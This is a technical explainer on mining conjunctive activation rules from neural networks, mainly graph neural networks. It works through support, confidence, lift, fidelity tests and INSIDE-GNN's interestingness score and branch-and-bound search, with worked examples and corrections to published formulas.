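# Mining conjunctive rules from hidden-layer activations: how such rules explain a neural network, and what the search costs

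## How hidden activations become a table, and a table becomes rules

Activation-rule mining explains a trained neural network using the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A neural network classifies an image or a molecule by passing it through layers of small arithmetic units. Training sets the weights of the hidden units, which are the units between input and output, and nobody decides in advance what each one should respond to. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records which hidden units are active on each, and searches the record for groups of units that are active together mainly when the network gives one output. Each group yields a rule such as "if units 3, 7 and 12 are all active, the network outputs class c". The condition is a conjunction because every unit in it has to be active.

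Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, cite earlier findings that networks often spread a concept over several units, so looking at units one at a time gives little meaningful information. Studying groups is harder because it requires searching for which units to look at together.

### From activations to a table

A hidden unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero. For inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 5 and the unit outputs 5. For inputs 1 and 3, the sum is −1 and the unit outputs 0.

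Zero is therefore a natural threshold, because an output of 0 adds nothing to any sum in the next layer, while a positive output contributes to every sum where its weight is nonzero. Writing 1 for a positive output and 0 otherwise gives the activation matrix, a table with a row per input and a column per hidden unit.

Cutting at zero discards the strength of each activation. Outputs of 0.01 and 10 both become 1, although the second has a thousand times the effect on the next layer. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may use the lost information, but accept the loss in return for crisp statements about which units act together. Activation functions other than ReLU lack such a convenient boundary. A sigmoid's output always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a cut at zero would mark every unit as active on every input. In *ActiMine-GNN* (2026), Raj and Mileo allow a separate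 threshold for each unit, which they choose on held-out data, with ReLU's zero as a special case. They binarise partly to remove differences in numerical scale between units and layers.

Several of the systems that mine activation rules work on graph neural networks. The input to such a network is a graph, for instance a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each node starts with a vector that encodes its label, such as carbon or oxygen. In a graph convolutional network, a common design, each layer computes a new vector for every node. It takes the previous vectors of the node and its neighbours, scales each one down according to how many connections the two nodes have, adds them up, multiplies the total by a matrix of learned weights and applies ReLU. After ℓ layers, a node's vector reflects everything within ℓ edges of it. The network classifies the whole graph from these node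 vectors. A hidden unit is one component of the vector, and the activation matrix has a row for every node of every graph, rather than one row per graph.

Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, use this arrangement for their system INSIDE-GNN, with three layers and 20 components per node in each layer. Their activation rule consists of a set of components and an output class. A graph activates the rule if at least one of its nodes has all the listed components switched on, whether or not other components are on. The class is the network's own output, even when that output is wrong, because the rules are meant to explain the network and not the chemistry.

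### Support, confidence and lift

Searching a table of 0s and 1s for columns that often contain 1s in the same rows is an old problem in data mining. The textbook chapter *Association Analysis* introduces it with shopping baskets, where each row is a purchase, each column is a product, and a rule might connect nappies with beer. Three of the chapter's quantities also apply to hidden units.

The support of a condition is the set of inputs on which it holds, or the number of them. Confidence is the share of those inputs that have the predicted output. Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all inputs that have that output, so a lift of 1 means the condition carries no information about that output.

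This example uses an invented network with four hidden units, h1 to h4, that assigns four of eight inputs to class A and the other four to class B.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |

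Four possible rules for class A score as follows.

| Condition | Support | Confidence for A | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1.0 |
| h3 | 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1.2 |
| h4 | 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1.2 |
| h3 and h4 | 3 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2.0 |

The pair h1 and h2 is active on six of the eight inputs but doesn't help tell the classes apart. The pair h3 and h4 is active on only three inputs, all in class A, so it forms a discriminative rule, one whose condition holds much more often for one class than for the other. Neither h3 nor h4 alone separates the classes nearly as well, which is why conjunctions are worth mining.

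Confidence should be read together with lift because classes are rarely balanced. The textbook chapter gives the example of 1,000 people, 800 of whom drink coffee. Of the 200 tea drinkers, 150 drink coffee, so the rule "tea, therefore coffee" has a confidence of 75%. But because 80% of all the people drink coffee, the rule's lift is only 0.94, which means that tea drinkers are slightly less likely than average to drink coffee. The Aids dataset of molecules, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use, has the same imbalance, with 1,600 of its 2,000 graphs in the positive class. For a network that reproduces those labels, a rule with 80% confidence for the positive class has a lift of 1, so it provides no information about the class.

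Lift also has a weakness, which is that it ignores how rare a condition is. In the invented table, a set of units active on only one input, from class A, would have a lift of 2.0, the same as the pair h3 and h4. The textbook chapter compares nine such measures on ten sets of counts, and one set ranks first by lift and last by correlation. It concludes that no measure is best for every use. The choice of score is therefore one of the main differences among the activation-rule systems.

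They also define support differently. In the textbook chapter, a rule's support covers only rows where the condition and the conclusion both hold. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues count graphs that have the right output and contain at least one activating node, whereas Raj and Mileo count activating nodes as a fraction of all nodes, whatever the output. In a toy example from the INSIDE-GNN paper, with four graphs of five or six nodes each, components 1 and 6 are on together in two nodes of one graph and one node of another, so the support is three when counting nodes and two when counting graphs.

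### The number of possible rules

A condition can include or omit each of K hidden units, so there are 2^K possible conjunctions, counting the empty one. Four units give 16, and the 20 units in one INSIDE-GNN layer give 1,048,576. If each rule can use units from only one layer, three layers and two output classes give about 6.3 million candidate rules. If rules could mix units from all three layers, the 60 units would allow more than 10^18 conjunctions.

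Each of the million candidates has to be compared with the rows of the table. DD, a collection of protein graphs, is the largest dataset by number of nodes in the INSIDE-GNN experiments. It has 1,168 graphs with an average of 268 nodes each, so its table has about 313,000 rows. Checking every conjunction against every row would take around 330 billion comparisons for a single layer, and each additional unit doubles that number.

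Adding a unit to a condition cannot raise its support, since every input that satisfies the longer condition also satisfies the shorter one. So if a set of units falls below a minimum support, every larger set that contains it does too, and the search can skip those larger sets without counting their support. In the textbook chapter's example with six products and a minimum support of three purchases, this cuts the number of candidate sets of up to three products from 41 to 13.

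Confidence and lift do not have this property. In the invented table, adding h4 to h3 raises the confidence for class A from 0.60 to 1.00, but adding h1 to h2 and h4 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.67. A low-scoring rule may score highly once more conditions are added, so a search for discriminative rules cannot drop a branch merely because its current score is low. This is why INSIDE-GNN's exhaustive search needs a separate upper bound on the score.

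The other regularity is that many sets have the same support. In the invented table, h2 is active wherever h3 is, so "h3" and "h2 and h3" cover the same five inputs and have the same confidence and lift. A set is closed if adding any other unit would lower its support, and one closed set can represent all the smaller sets that cover the same inputs. The 15 non-empty sets of the invented table reduce to nine closed ones. The reduction is often larger. In the textbook chapter's table of ten rows and 15 columns, 93 frequent sets reduce to four.

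The closed version of the discriminative pair has a small drawback. It is "h2, h3 and h4", which includes an extra unit that is active nearly everywhere and does nothing to separate the classes. The two versions hold on the same rows, so nothing in the activation matrix favors either one. Counting rows also cannot show which of the units the network relies on.

### Why frequency alone fails

The classical approach sets a minimum support and returns every set above it. On hidden activations, this produces far too many sets, a problem data miners call a pattern explosion. A single node with ten of its 20 components switched on adds to the support of 1,023 different sets, and a few groups of units that usually fire together are enough to fill the output with variants of the same finding. According to Fischer and colleagues, methods that mine by frequency or by statistical tests typically return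 millions of rules even for small datasets, which is too many for a person to read.

Raising the minimum support shortens the list but removes the wrong entries. In the invented table, a minimum support of four keeps the uninformative pair h1 and h2 and removes the discriminative pair h3 and h4. The later systems therefore add another criterion. INSIDE-GNN, for example, ranks rules by how far they depart from what the user already expects of the table.

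*Deep Logic Networks* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2018) extracts rules from deep belief networks, an older kind of network built by stacking two-layer models and training them one at a time. Its algorithm derives one rule for each hidden unit from the weights, without counting which units are active together. One variant adds a simple rule for each pairing of a top-layer unit with an output class. Fischer and colleagues and Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues both cite the paper as a warning, saying that its method mines association rules and suffers from an explosion of patterns, but that description does not fit the algorithm.

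For a hidden unit with weights 3, −2.5 and 0.4 from inputs x1, x2 and x3, the algorithm starts with a rule containing all three inputs, with x2 negated because its weight is negative. It computes the average absolute weight, 1.97, and drops any input whose absolute weight is at most half of that, which removes x3. The new average is 2.75. Both remaining absolute weights exceed half of it, so the algorithm stops with the rule "h if and only if x1 and not x2", at a confidence of 2.75. "Confidence" here summarizes the weights, so it can exceed 1 and does not measure the share of inputs in a class. The algorithm produces one rule per hidden unit, and its running time grows with the number of inputs times the number of hidden units.

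Pattern explosion is a real problem for frequency-based mining, but Tran and d'Avila Garcez's paper is a poor illustration of it. They report a loss of accuracy instead. On images of handwritten digits, the rules were on average about 15% less accurate than the networks they came from.

### Older ways of extracting rules

Researchers have been extracting rules from neural networks since 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, review 89 papers and keep a three-way division of methods that dates from the 1990s. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods find conditions under which each hidden and output unit is active, then chain these conditions into rules from input to output. Eclectic methods also examine the hidden units, but write their rules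 directly in terms of inputs and outputs.

Activation-rule mining uses the network's internal activations, so it is closest to the decompositional methods, but its rules usually link hidden units to the output without reaching back to the inputs. A rule such as "If h3 and h4 are active, the output is A" mentions nothing that a chemist or a radiologist would recognise, so someone still has to find out what the inputs that activate h3 and h4 have in common. The older decompositional methods mostly avoided this step by tracing their rules back to the inputs, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues find most of them suited only to shallow networks.

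### Masks and how to test them

One way to relate a rule to the input is to mark the part of the input that activates it. In a graph, these are the nodes whose rows satisfy the rule's condition, perhaps with some of their surroundings. The marked part is called a mask, and it is claimed to be responsible for the network's output. Two experiments test this claim.

The removal test deletes the mask and measures how much the prediction changes. If the network gave its chosen class a probability of 0.95 on the whole graph and 0.30 without the mask, the score is 0.65, and higher is better. The keep test deletes everything except the mask. If the probability is then 0.90, the score is 0.05, and lower is better. Researchers average these scores over many graphs, or count how often the predicted class changes.

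The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a network labels a molecule as harmful if it contains at least one of two chemical groups, and a molecule contains both. A mask over one group passes the keep test, because the probability drops only from 0.95 to 0.93, but fails the removal test, because the other group holds the probability at 0.94. If the network instead requires both groups, the same mask passes the removal test, because the probability falls to 0.05, but fails the keep test, because the kept part alone reaches only 0.10. The keep test measures whether the mask is sufficient for the output, and the removal test measures whether it is necessary. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls the corresponding measures probability of sufficiency and probability of necessity.

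*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formula that combines the two scores into one, the harmonic mean of the removal score and one minus the keep score. The first molecule gets 0.02 and the second 0.26. The combined score is low when a mask fails either test, but it doesn't show which one the mask failed.

Neither test means much unless the size of the mask is known. A mask over the entire graph gets a perfect keep score of zero because it keeps everything, and removing it leaves the network with no input. Sparsity is the share of the input outside the mask, so marking five of 25 nodes gives a sparsity of 0.8. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) recommends comparing methods only at equal sparsity. In its experiments on synthetic graphs that contain either a five-node ring or a house-shaped motif, random masks at a sparsity of 0.6 to 0.7 already scored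 0.49 on the removal test, so a careless comparison could make a method look much better than it is. The best of seven explanation methods scored 0.86, and three did worse than random.

The names of these measures vary more than the measures do. In the INSIDE-GNN papers, "fidelity" is the removal test and "infidelity" is the keep test. Raj and Mileo use "fidelity" for a keep test in which higher is better, the share of graphs whose predicted class stays the same when only the mask remains. They use "sparsity" for the share of the graph kept, rather than the share removed, so their 0.17 corresponds to 0.83 in the usual sense. In the older literature on rule extraction, "fidelity" is the rate at which a set of rules gives the same output as the network, with no mask involved.

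## INSIDE-GNN: ranking rules by how far they depart from prior beliefs

INSIDE-GNN ranks activation rules by how much they add to what someone would already expect from knowing how often each hidden unit is active. For example, two units that are each active at nearly every node will also be active together at most nodes, so a rule that pairs them has high support but adds little. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues built the ranking score on FORSIED, a general framework for data mining, and added a comparison between the network's two output classes.

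### Interest as surprise

The framework comes from *An Information Theoretic Framework for Data Mining* (De Bie, 2011), which treats data mining as communication between an algorithm that can access all the data and a person who can take in only a small part of them. A probability distribution represents what the person believes about the data. A pattern is any statement that rules out some possibilities, and its information is −log2 of the probability the distribution assigns to it. A statement with probability 1/2 carries one bit, one with probability 1/8 carries three, and one the person was already sure of carries none.

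Measures of this kind are called subjective because the same pattern can be informative to one person and useless to another. Support and confidence count as objective because they depend only on the data. De Bie also lets the distribution describe whatever the person is not interested in, whether or not they believe it. This looser reading suits hidden activations better, since hardly anyone has beliefs about how often a particular hidden unit is active.

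In this framework, a pattern can be interesting without helping to predict anything, so a method that explains a network's outputs has to bring them in separately. De Bie sketches one way to do this, using a distribution that describes beliefs about the labels given the inputs. INSIDE-GNN instead uses a distribution that describes the activations, and compares how surprising a rule is in one class with how surprising it is in the other.

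### A prior that knows only totals

INSIDE-GNN gives each layer its own background model, which assigns every cell of the activation matrix a probability of being 1. The probabilities in each row must add up to the number of units active at that node, and those in each column to the number of nodes where that unit is active. Many sets of probabilities match these totals. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues choose the set with maximum entropy, which leaves as much uncertainty about the cells as the totals permit. They argue, as De Bie does, that any other choice would add information that the totals do not contain.

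Suppose the person knew only that a unit is active at 13 of 21 nodes. The maximum-entropy model would give it a probability of 13/21, or 0.62, at every node. Adding the row totals raises that probability at nodes with many active units and lowers it at nodes with few. De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, derives the exact form. Each node gets a factor a, each unit gets a factor b, and their product is the odds that the unit is active at that node:

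p / (1 − p) = a × b

A probability of 0.75, for example, corresponds to odds of 3. A standard optimisation routine adjusts the factors until the expected totals equal the observed ones.

In this model the cells are independent. De Bie proves that this follows from maximising entropy when the person knows only expected totals, although the INSIDE-GNN paper lists it as an assumption. Fitting the model also takes little compute, because nodes with the same number of active units share a factor. With 20 units, a row can have only 21 different totals, so even the table for the DD proteins, with about 313,000 rows, needs at most 21 node factors and 20 unit factors.

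### From bits to a contrastive score

To score a rule, INSIDE-GNN takes the graphs that support it, so support in this section counts graphs. At any activating node, the rule's information is the sum of −log2 p over the rule's units. If several nodes of a graph activate the rule, only the most surprising one counts. Adding up these values gives the information content:

IC = sum, over supporting graphs, of the largest Σ −log2 p among the activating nodes

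Each graph contributes only one node, so a protein with 200 activating nodes isn't counted 200 times. The formula in the INSIDE-GNN paper takes the maximum over all of a graph's nodes, including those that don't activate the rule, but the paper's worked example uses only activating nodes. *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, by Kamal, Vincent and colleagues, adds that restriction to the formula.

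A rule with many units can accumulate a lot of information and still be hard to read. INSIDE-GNN therefore divides the information content by a description length of 0.6 for each unit plus 1 for the rule. For a rule with n units, the subjective interestingness is

SI = IC / (0.6n + 1)

The contrastive score compares this quantity across the two classes:

SI_SG = w_own × SI(own class) − w_other × SI(other class)

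The larger class has a weight of 1, and the smaller class has a weight equal to the larger class's size divided by its own. In the Aids dataset, positive molecules outnumber negative ones four to one, so each negative molecule would have a weight of 4 if the network reproduced the labels. A rule that held for a quarter of each class, with the same surprise per molecule, would then score zero.

INSIDE-GNN searches exhaustively for the rule with the highest contrastive score, adds it to the list and updates the background model. The update sets the probability of the rule's units to 1 at every node that activates the rule. Since −log2 1 is zero, the same rule would now carry no information, and a close variant would carry information only from its extra cells. INSIDE-GNN repeats the search until it has ten rules for the layer and class, or until the best score falls below 10.

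*Explainable Subgraphs with Surprising Densities* (2020) describes a similar system, which mines attributed networks by subjective interest. Its top patterns for a publication network, listed before any update, show why the update is needed. The first was that nodes inside and outside the USA shared 335 links, compared with about 766 expected under the prior. The second and third were the same finding with "not China" or "not Australia" added to the description. Ranking the patterns only once would fill a list of ten with such near-copies.

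### The four-graph example

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues illustrate the score with the toy example from the previous section, which has four graphs with 21 nodes in total and six units per node. The network assigns graphs G1 and G2 to class 1, and G3 and G4 to class 0. Their rule is "if units 1 and 6 are active, the output is class 1". Two nodes of G1 and one of G2 activate it, and no node of G3 or G4 does. They calculate an information content of 3.13 bits from four probabilities in a table of the initial background model. Dividing this by the description length of 2.2 gives 1.42, which is also the contrastive score because the other class contributes nothing.

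The four probabilities come from the wrong columns of the published table. Units 1 to 6 have 5, 9, 10, 5, 13 and 10 active cells. In the table, the probabilities are highest in the first column, equal in the second and third, slightly lower in the fourth, and equal and lowest in the last two, which matches the totals in descending order (13, 10, 10, 9, 5 and 5). The column headed "component 1" therefore belongs to unit 5, which is active most often, while unit 1 is tied for least often. With the right columns, the rule has 3.85 bits of information and a score of 1.75.

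The table's second fault is that its entries are not the maximum-entropy solution. Moving from a node with three active units to one with four multiplies every probability in the table by about 1.37, whereas in a maximum-entropy model the same step multiplies the odds by a constant factor. The totals don't match either, since one node of G3 has no active units but its probabilities in the table add up to 1.07. De Bie warns against a simpler model that multiplies row and column totals, because it exaggerates the probabilities where both totals are high and can push them past 1. The published table has a similar bias. It gives the most common unit a probability of 0.999 at nodes with four active units, where the correct figure is 0.86.

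Fitting the odds formula to the example gives 4.09 bits and a score of 1.86. In this fit, going from three active units to four multiplies the odds by 2.17 for both unit 1 (from 0.41 to 0.88) and unit 6 (from 1.39 to 3.01).

| Background model | Unit 1 in G1 | Unit 6 in G1 | Unit 1 in G2 | Unit 6 in G2 | Information (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 3.13 | 1.42 |
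| Columns matched to units | 0.346 | 0.556 | 0.474 | 0.762 | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.289 | 0.581 | 0.468 | 0.750 | 4.09 | 1.86 |

The published version makes unit 1 in G2 look almost certain, but it is the second most surprising of the four cells. These errors are in an illustration, and the paper cites De Bie's solution for the model itself, so the software may well compute the model correctly. All the scores below use the maximum-entropy version.

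### Surprise against the prior, separation of the classes

A rule can contrast with what the background model expects, or its frequency in one class can contrast with its frequency in the other. Weighted relative accuracy, a standard score for finding distinctive subgroups, measures only the difference between classes:

WRAcc = share of inputs on which the condition holds × (confidence − share of all inputs in the class)

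The measure has no background model. With two classes of equal size, it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the condition holds on all of one class and none of the other. Unlike lift, it also depends on how rare the condition is. In the previous section's eight-input table, the pair h3 and h4 scores 0.19, while a condition that holds on only one class A input scores 0.06.

The four graphs contain rules that rank very differently by surprise and by separation.

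| Condition for class 1 | Graphs in class 1 | Graphs in class 0 | SI, class 1 | SI, class 0 | Contrastive score | WRAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1.86 | 0 | 1.86 | 0.25 |
| Unit 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1.81 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.25 |
| Units 3 and 5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1.98 | 1.28 | 0.70 | 0 |

Units 3 and 5 together are the most surprising of these conditions in class 1, but they are active together in all four graphs, so their presence doesn't help predict the output. The subtraction lowers their score but leaves it above zero, because the only activating node in G3 has four active units. The model assigns the pair a fairly high probability there, so it contributes only 0.64 bits, compared with 2.18 in each of the other graphs. A positive contrastive score therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule is discriminative, even when the classes are the same size.

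Adding unit 6 to a rule that contains only unit 1 raises the score from 1.81 to 1.86, even though both rules pick out exactly the same graphs and unit 6 alone has a contrastive score of zero. The score rises because unit 6 adds about 1.2 bits, a gain of 41%, while the description length grows by only 38%, from 1.6 to 2.2. These four graphs therefore give no support for reading the rule to mean that the network needs both units to recognise class 1.

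Conversely, a rule can separate the classes perfectly and still score low if the row totals alone distinguish the classes. Suppose each node has 19 of 20 units active in the 50 graphs of class A, but only one active in the 50 graphs of class B, with the activity spread evenly over the units. Any pair of units is active together somewhere in every class A graph and nowhere in class B, so its weighted relative accuracy is the maximum, 0.25. But the background model already gives each of those active cells in class A a probability of 0.95, so each contributes only 0.074 bits of information. The pair scores 3.4, and no conjunction of more units can score above 6.2. INSIDE-GNN would return no rule for class A because its cutoff is 10.

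In their experiments, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also found surprising rules that hold about equally often in both classes. They consider these rules worth keeping because they capture general properties of the graphs. They state that their aim is a small set of rules that together cover all the graphs, not rules that each discriminate strongly. They add that a rule present in both classes may still separate the classes by the number of nodes that activate it, but the score counts one node per graph, so it does not reward such a difference directly.

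Other rules score well on the simpler measure, weighted relative accuracy. BA2 is a set of 1,000 synthetic graphs, half of which contain a house-shaped motif and half a five-node ring. One six-unit rule for the house class holds in 474 graphs of that class and 16 of the other. If the network assigns 500 graphs to each class, the rule's weighted relative accuracy is 0.23, close to the maximum.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use weighted relative accuracy later, to find descriptions of the nodes that activate a rule. They acknowledge that they could have used subjective interestingness there too, and say only that they chose a more usual measure. For choosing the rules themselves, the main drawback of weighted relative accuracy is that it doesn't account for earlier results. Once INSIDE-GNN has reported units 1 and 6, the score of unit 1 alone drops from 1.81 to 0.68. Its weighted relative accuracy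 stays at 0.25, so a ranking by that measure would list both the pair and unit 1 alone.

### The price of a unit

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues say that the cost of 0.6 per unit expresses a slight preference for short rules. *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022), an article on translating the rules into subgraphs, cites Deng's recommendation to tune this cost toward shorter or longer patterns. Neither paper derives the value. *Subjectively Interesting Subgroup Discovery on Real-valued Targets* (2017) uses the same kind of formula with a cost of 0.1 per condition. It gives no principled way to choose the number, and argues that the right value depends on human cognition rather than statistical model selection.

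The choice of per-unit weight can change which rule ranks first. In the four-graph example, the pair of units 1 and 6 scores higher than unit 1 alone when the weight is below about 0.71. At 0.8 the order reverses, with 1.60 for unit 1 and 1.57 for the pair. The preference for short rules also weakens as rules grow. A second unit must raise the information content by 38% to keep the score from falling, while an eleventh must raise it by only 9%.

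Changing the fixed term from 1 leaves the ranking unchanged only if the per-unit term changes in proportion, although the INSIDE-GNN paper says that the fixed term does not affect the ranking. With 0.6 per unit and a fixed term of 0.5, for example, unit 1 alone would score 2.63 and the pair 2.40. The ranking depends on the ratio of the two terms, so one of them can be set to 1 without loss, but the value chosen for the other can still change the ranking.

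Dividing information by length is one option among several. De Bie suggests maximising information under a cap on description length, or subtracting the length from the information, depending on what the person wants. The argument for the ratio is in the earlier paper, which scores tiles (sets of rows and columns whose cells are all 1). If a person can absorb only a limited amount of description, repeatedly picking the tile that adds the most information per unit of length yields at least 63% of the information that any set of tiles of the same total length could give. This guarantee does not apply to INSIDE-GNN, because it picks rules by a difference between two classes and not by the information they add.

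The tile score's description length also includes the rows, not just the columns. INSIDE-GNN counts only the units, although it calculates information content as if the person learns which nodes activate the rule. The statement "if units 1 and 6 are active, the output is class 1" doesn't tell them that. As a result, a rule's score grows with the number of graphs while its description length stays fixed. Six copies of the four example graphs would raise the score of units 1 and 6 from 1.86 to 11.1, above the cutoff of 10, though the rule would be no better at separating the classes. The same cutoff is therefore easier to pass on the 4,337 molecules of the Mutagen dataset than on the 1,113 graphs of the Proteins dataset.

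### Independent cells, bare totals and separate layers

The score is a simple sum because the background model treats cells as independent, but real activations are not. Two units with nearly the same incoming weights will be active at the same nodes, and the model counts each of those nodes as a separate coincidence. Neighbouring nodes also tend to have similar vectors, because each layer mixes a node's vector with those of its neighbours. Taking one node per graph limits the effect of similar neighbours but not of similar units.

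The update can also make later rules look less surprising than they are. After INSIDE-GNN reports units 1 and 6, it sets both cells to 1 at the first node of G1 and leaves the other four unchanged. The expected number of active units at that node is then 4.13, although the actual total is three. De Bie accepts that an update can break the initial beliefs, and welcomes it where those beliefs were wrong, but these totals were correct. A person who knew that exactly three units were active would give unit 2 a probability of about 0.19 at this node, since only one of the remaining four units can be active, but the model's probability stays at 0.525. The next rule to include unit 2 there would therefore gain 0.9 bits instead of 2.4.

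The totals also capture little of what a person might know. A chemist knows which atoms are oxygen and which bonds connect them, and would expect two oxygen atoms in identical surroundings to activate the same units. The background model gives two nodes the same probabilities whenever they have the same number of active units, whatever the atoms are. The term "subjective" fits the general framework better than this use of it, because INSIDE-GNN computes the totals from the activation matrix and nobody supplies any beliefs. Two people with very different knowledge would therefore get the same rules.

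De Bie argues that missing beliefs spoil only the first few results, because once the algorithm has reported the obvious patterns, the updated model contains them and the search moves on. This argument is weaker when the list stops at ten rules, since obvious ones take up places. The update also records individual cells and not the regularity behind them, so the model never captures the fact that oxygen atoms behave alike. The framework doesn't require this restriction. *Formalizing complex prior information to quantify subjective interestingness of frequent pattern sets* (2011) scores patterns against several richer kinds of prior knowledge, using a method that can also be applied iteratively.

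Each layer has its own background model, so an update in one layer has no effect on the others. If a rule in layer 3 covers the same graphs as a rule in layer 1, for the same reason, it keeps its full score and the list contains the finding twice. Mining the layers separately does give each rule a known radius. A rule from layer 2 depends on what lies within two edges of a node. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use that radius when they look for subgraphs that describe the rule, so the description doesn't go beyond what the layer could have captured. In their experiments, contrastive scores rose from the first layer to the third, and the most discriminative rules on BA2, Aids, DD and Proteins came from the last layer.

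## INSIDE-GNN's exhaustive search and its running time

INSIDE-GNN searches a layer's 2^20 conjunctions again for each rule. At ten rules per layer and class, a network with three layers and two classes needs 60 searches. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use branch and bound, a general method that splits the candidates into smaller and smaller groups and skips a group when a calculation shows that nothing in it can be better than the best candidate found so far.

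### Branching and closure

The search is recursive. Each call works on a partial rule, in which every unit is chosen, excluded or still available. If no units are available, the rule is complete and the call compares the rule's score with the best so far. Otherwise, the call takes the first available unit and makes two further calls, one with that unit chosen and one with it excluded. Without shortcuts, 20 units would take 2,097,151 calls.

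The first shortcut is the closure step. Before branching, the call adds every unit that leaves the set of supporting graphs in the target class unchanged. If one of those units is already excluded, the call abandons the branch, on the grounds that the search has covered the same graphs in the branch where it chose that unit.

The second shortcut is an upper bound on the score of any completion of the partial rule. If the bound is below the best score so far, the call returns without branching. The paper's pseudocode sets the best score to zero only once, before the first of the ten searches. A working version has to reset it before each search; otherwise the second search would discard every rule that scores below the first search's best.

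### Deriving the upper bound

Let A be the chosen units and P the available ones. Every completion B contains all of A and possibly some units from P. The contrastive score is a weighted difference between two ratios of information to description length, so the bound uses the largest possible ratio for the target class and the smallest possible ratio for the other class.

Adding units to a rule can only reduce the number of target-class graphs that support it, so B has no more of them than A. The information from each graph grows with every added unit, so for B it is at most the information of A and P together. B's description is at least as long as A's.

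In the other class, some graphs have a node where all the units in A and P are active. These graphs support every completion, and each contributes at least the information of A alone. The description of B is at most as long as that of A and P together. This gives

UB = w_own × I_own(A ∪ P) / (0.6|A| + 1) − w_other × I_other(A) / (0.6|A ∪ P| + 1)

I_own sums over the target-class graphs that support A, and I_other sums over the other-class graphs that have a node with all of A ∪ P active.

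Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write "A & A.Pot" where this formula has A ∪ P, and define "&" as a bitwise "and", which keeps only the units that are in both groups. But when the algorithm chooses a unit, it removes that unit from the available group, so the chosen and available groups never overlap. With a bitwise "and", the bound could never exceed zero, and the search would discard everything after its first rule with a positive score. The bound therefore has to use the union. Kamal and colleagues use the same symbol when they restate the bound.

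### A search over four units

The following invented table has ten inputs, each treated as a graph with a single node.

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 6, 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |

Each input activates two of the four units, and each unit is active on half the inputs. The background model therefore gives every cell a probability of 0.5, and every active cell in a rule is worth one bit. The classes are the same size, so both weights are 1.

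The search for class A starts with nothing chosen. The bound is then 20, which is five inputs times four bits each, divided by a description length of 1. Choosing h1 lowers the bound to 10, and adding h2 lowers it to 5.45. The search ends after stopping in ten places, listed here in order.

| Chosen | Excluded | Available | Why the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | – | h4 | No class A input has all three; closure adds h4 and the score is 0 |
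| h1, h2, h4 | h3 | – | Closure would add h3 |
| h1, h2 | h3, h4 | – | Complete, with a score of 2.73, the best so far |
| h1, h3 | h2 | h4 | The bound is 1.36 |
| h1, h4 | h2, h3 | – | Closure would add h2 and h3 |
| h1 | h2, h3, h4 | – | Complete, but scores only 1.88 |
| h2 | h1 | h3, h4 | Closure would add h1 |
| h3 | h1, h2 | h4 | The bound is 1.59 |
| h4 | h1, h2, h3 | – | Closure would add h3 |
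| – | all four | – | The empty rule scores 0 |

The bound for h3 uses both terms of the formula. Two class A inputs support h3, and each could contribute at most two bits once h4 is added, so the first term is 4/1.6 = 2.5. Two class B inputs have both h3 and h4 active, so they support any completion and each contribute at least one bit. This makes the second term 2/2.2 = 0.91, and subtracting it from the first gives a bound of 1.59.

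The search takes 19 calls, compared with 31 for the full tree. The largest saving, six calls, comes from the closure step at h2, where two units are still available.

### Where the bound prunes little

When the search excludes h1, the bound is 15, although the best rule without h1 scores only 0.63. The bound is loose because it combines the information of the longest possible rule with the description length of the shortest. At the start of a search over 20 units, the longest description is 13 and the shortest is 1, so the first term is 13 times too large even for the full conjunction. With ten units chosen and ten available, the longest description is still 1.9 times the shortest. Most pruning must therefore happen deep in the tree, where cutting a branch saves few calls.

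The subtraction hardly helps near the top either. It counts only graphs with a node where every chosen and available unit is active, and there may be no such node while many units are available. The bound then has no penalty for the other class, so a partial rule that holds equally often in both classes can have as high a bound as a promising one.

Dense activations make this worse. If most units are active at most nodes, adding a unit to a conjunction loses few supporting graphs, and the first term stays high. Large graphs, such as the DD proteins, have a similar effect because a graph supports a conjunction if even one node activates it, so a long conjunction still has many chances to hold.

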